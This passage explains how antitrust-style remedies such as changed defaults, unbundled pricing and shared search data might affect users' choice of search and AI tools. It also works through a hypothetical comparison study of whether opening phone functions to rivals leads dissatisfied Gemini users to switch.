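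Changing a default can move many more people, including those who never thought about leaving, so a large shift would not by itself show that they had been dissatisfied. A lower price for a package without the unwanted product mainly helps employers, who choose the software and pay for it. Their staff benefit only if the employer listens to them. Sharing search data works more slowly. It could help people who tried a rival and went back to Google because the rival's answers were out of date, but it does little for someone who objects to Google's conduct and already finds ChatGPT good enough.

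To test whether rivals' limited access to phone functions kept unhappy users on Gemini, researchers would have to measure users' satisfaction before access changed and follow the same people afterwards. Suppose they follow 1,000 Gemini users on phones that open their functions to rivals and 1,000 on similar phones that do not, and 200 people in each group are dissatisfied with Gemini beforehand. If 60 of those 200 make a rival their main tool on the open phones and 20 do so on the others, better access probably led about 40 people to switch, or a fifth of the dissatisfied users on the open phones. If about 20 switch in both groups, something else kept the rest on Gemini, such as their stored conversations, or they disliked the trouble of switching more than they disliked Gemini.
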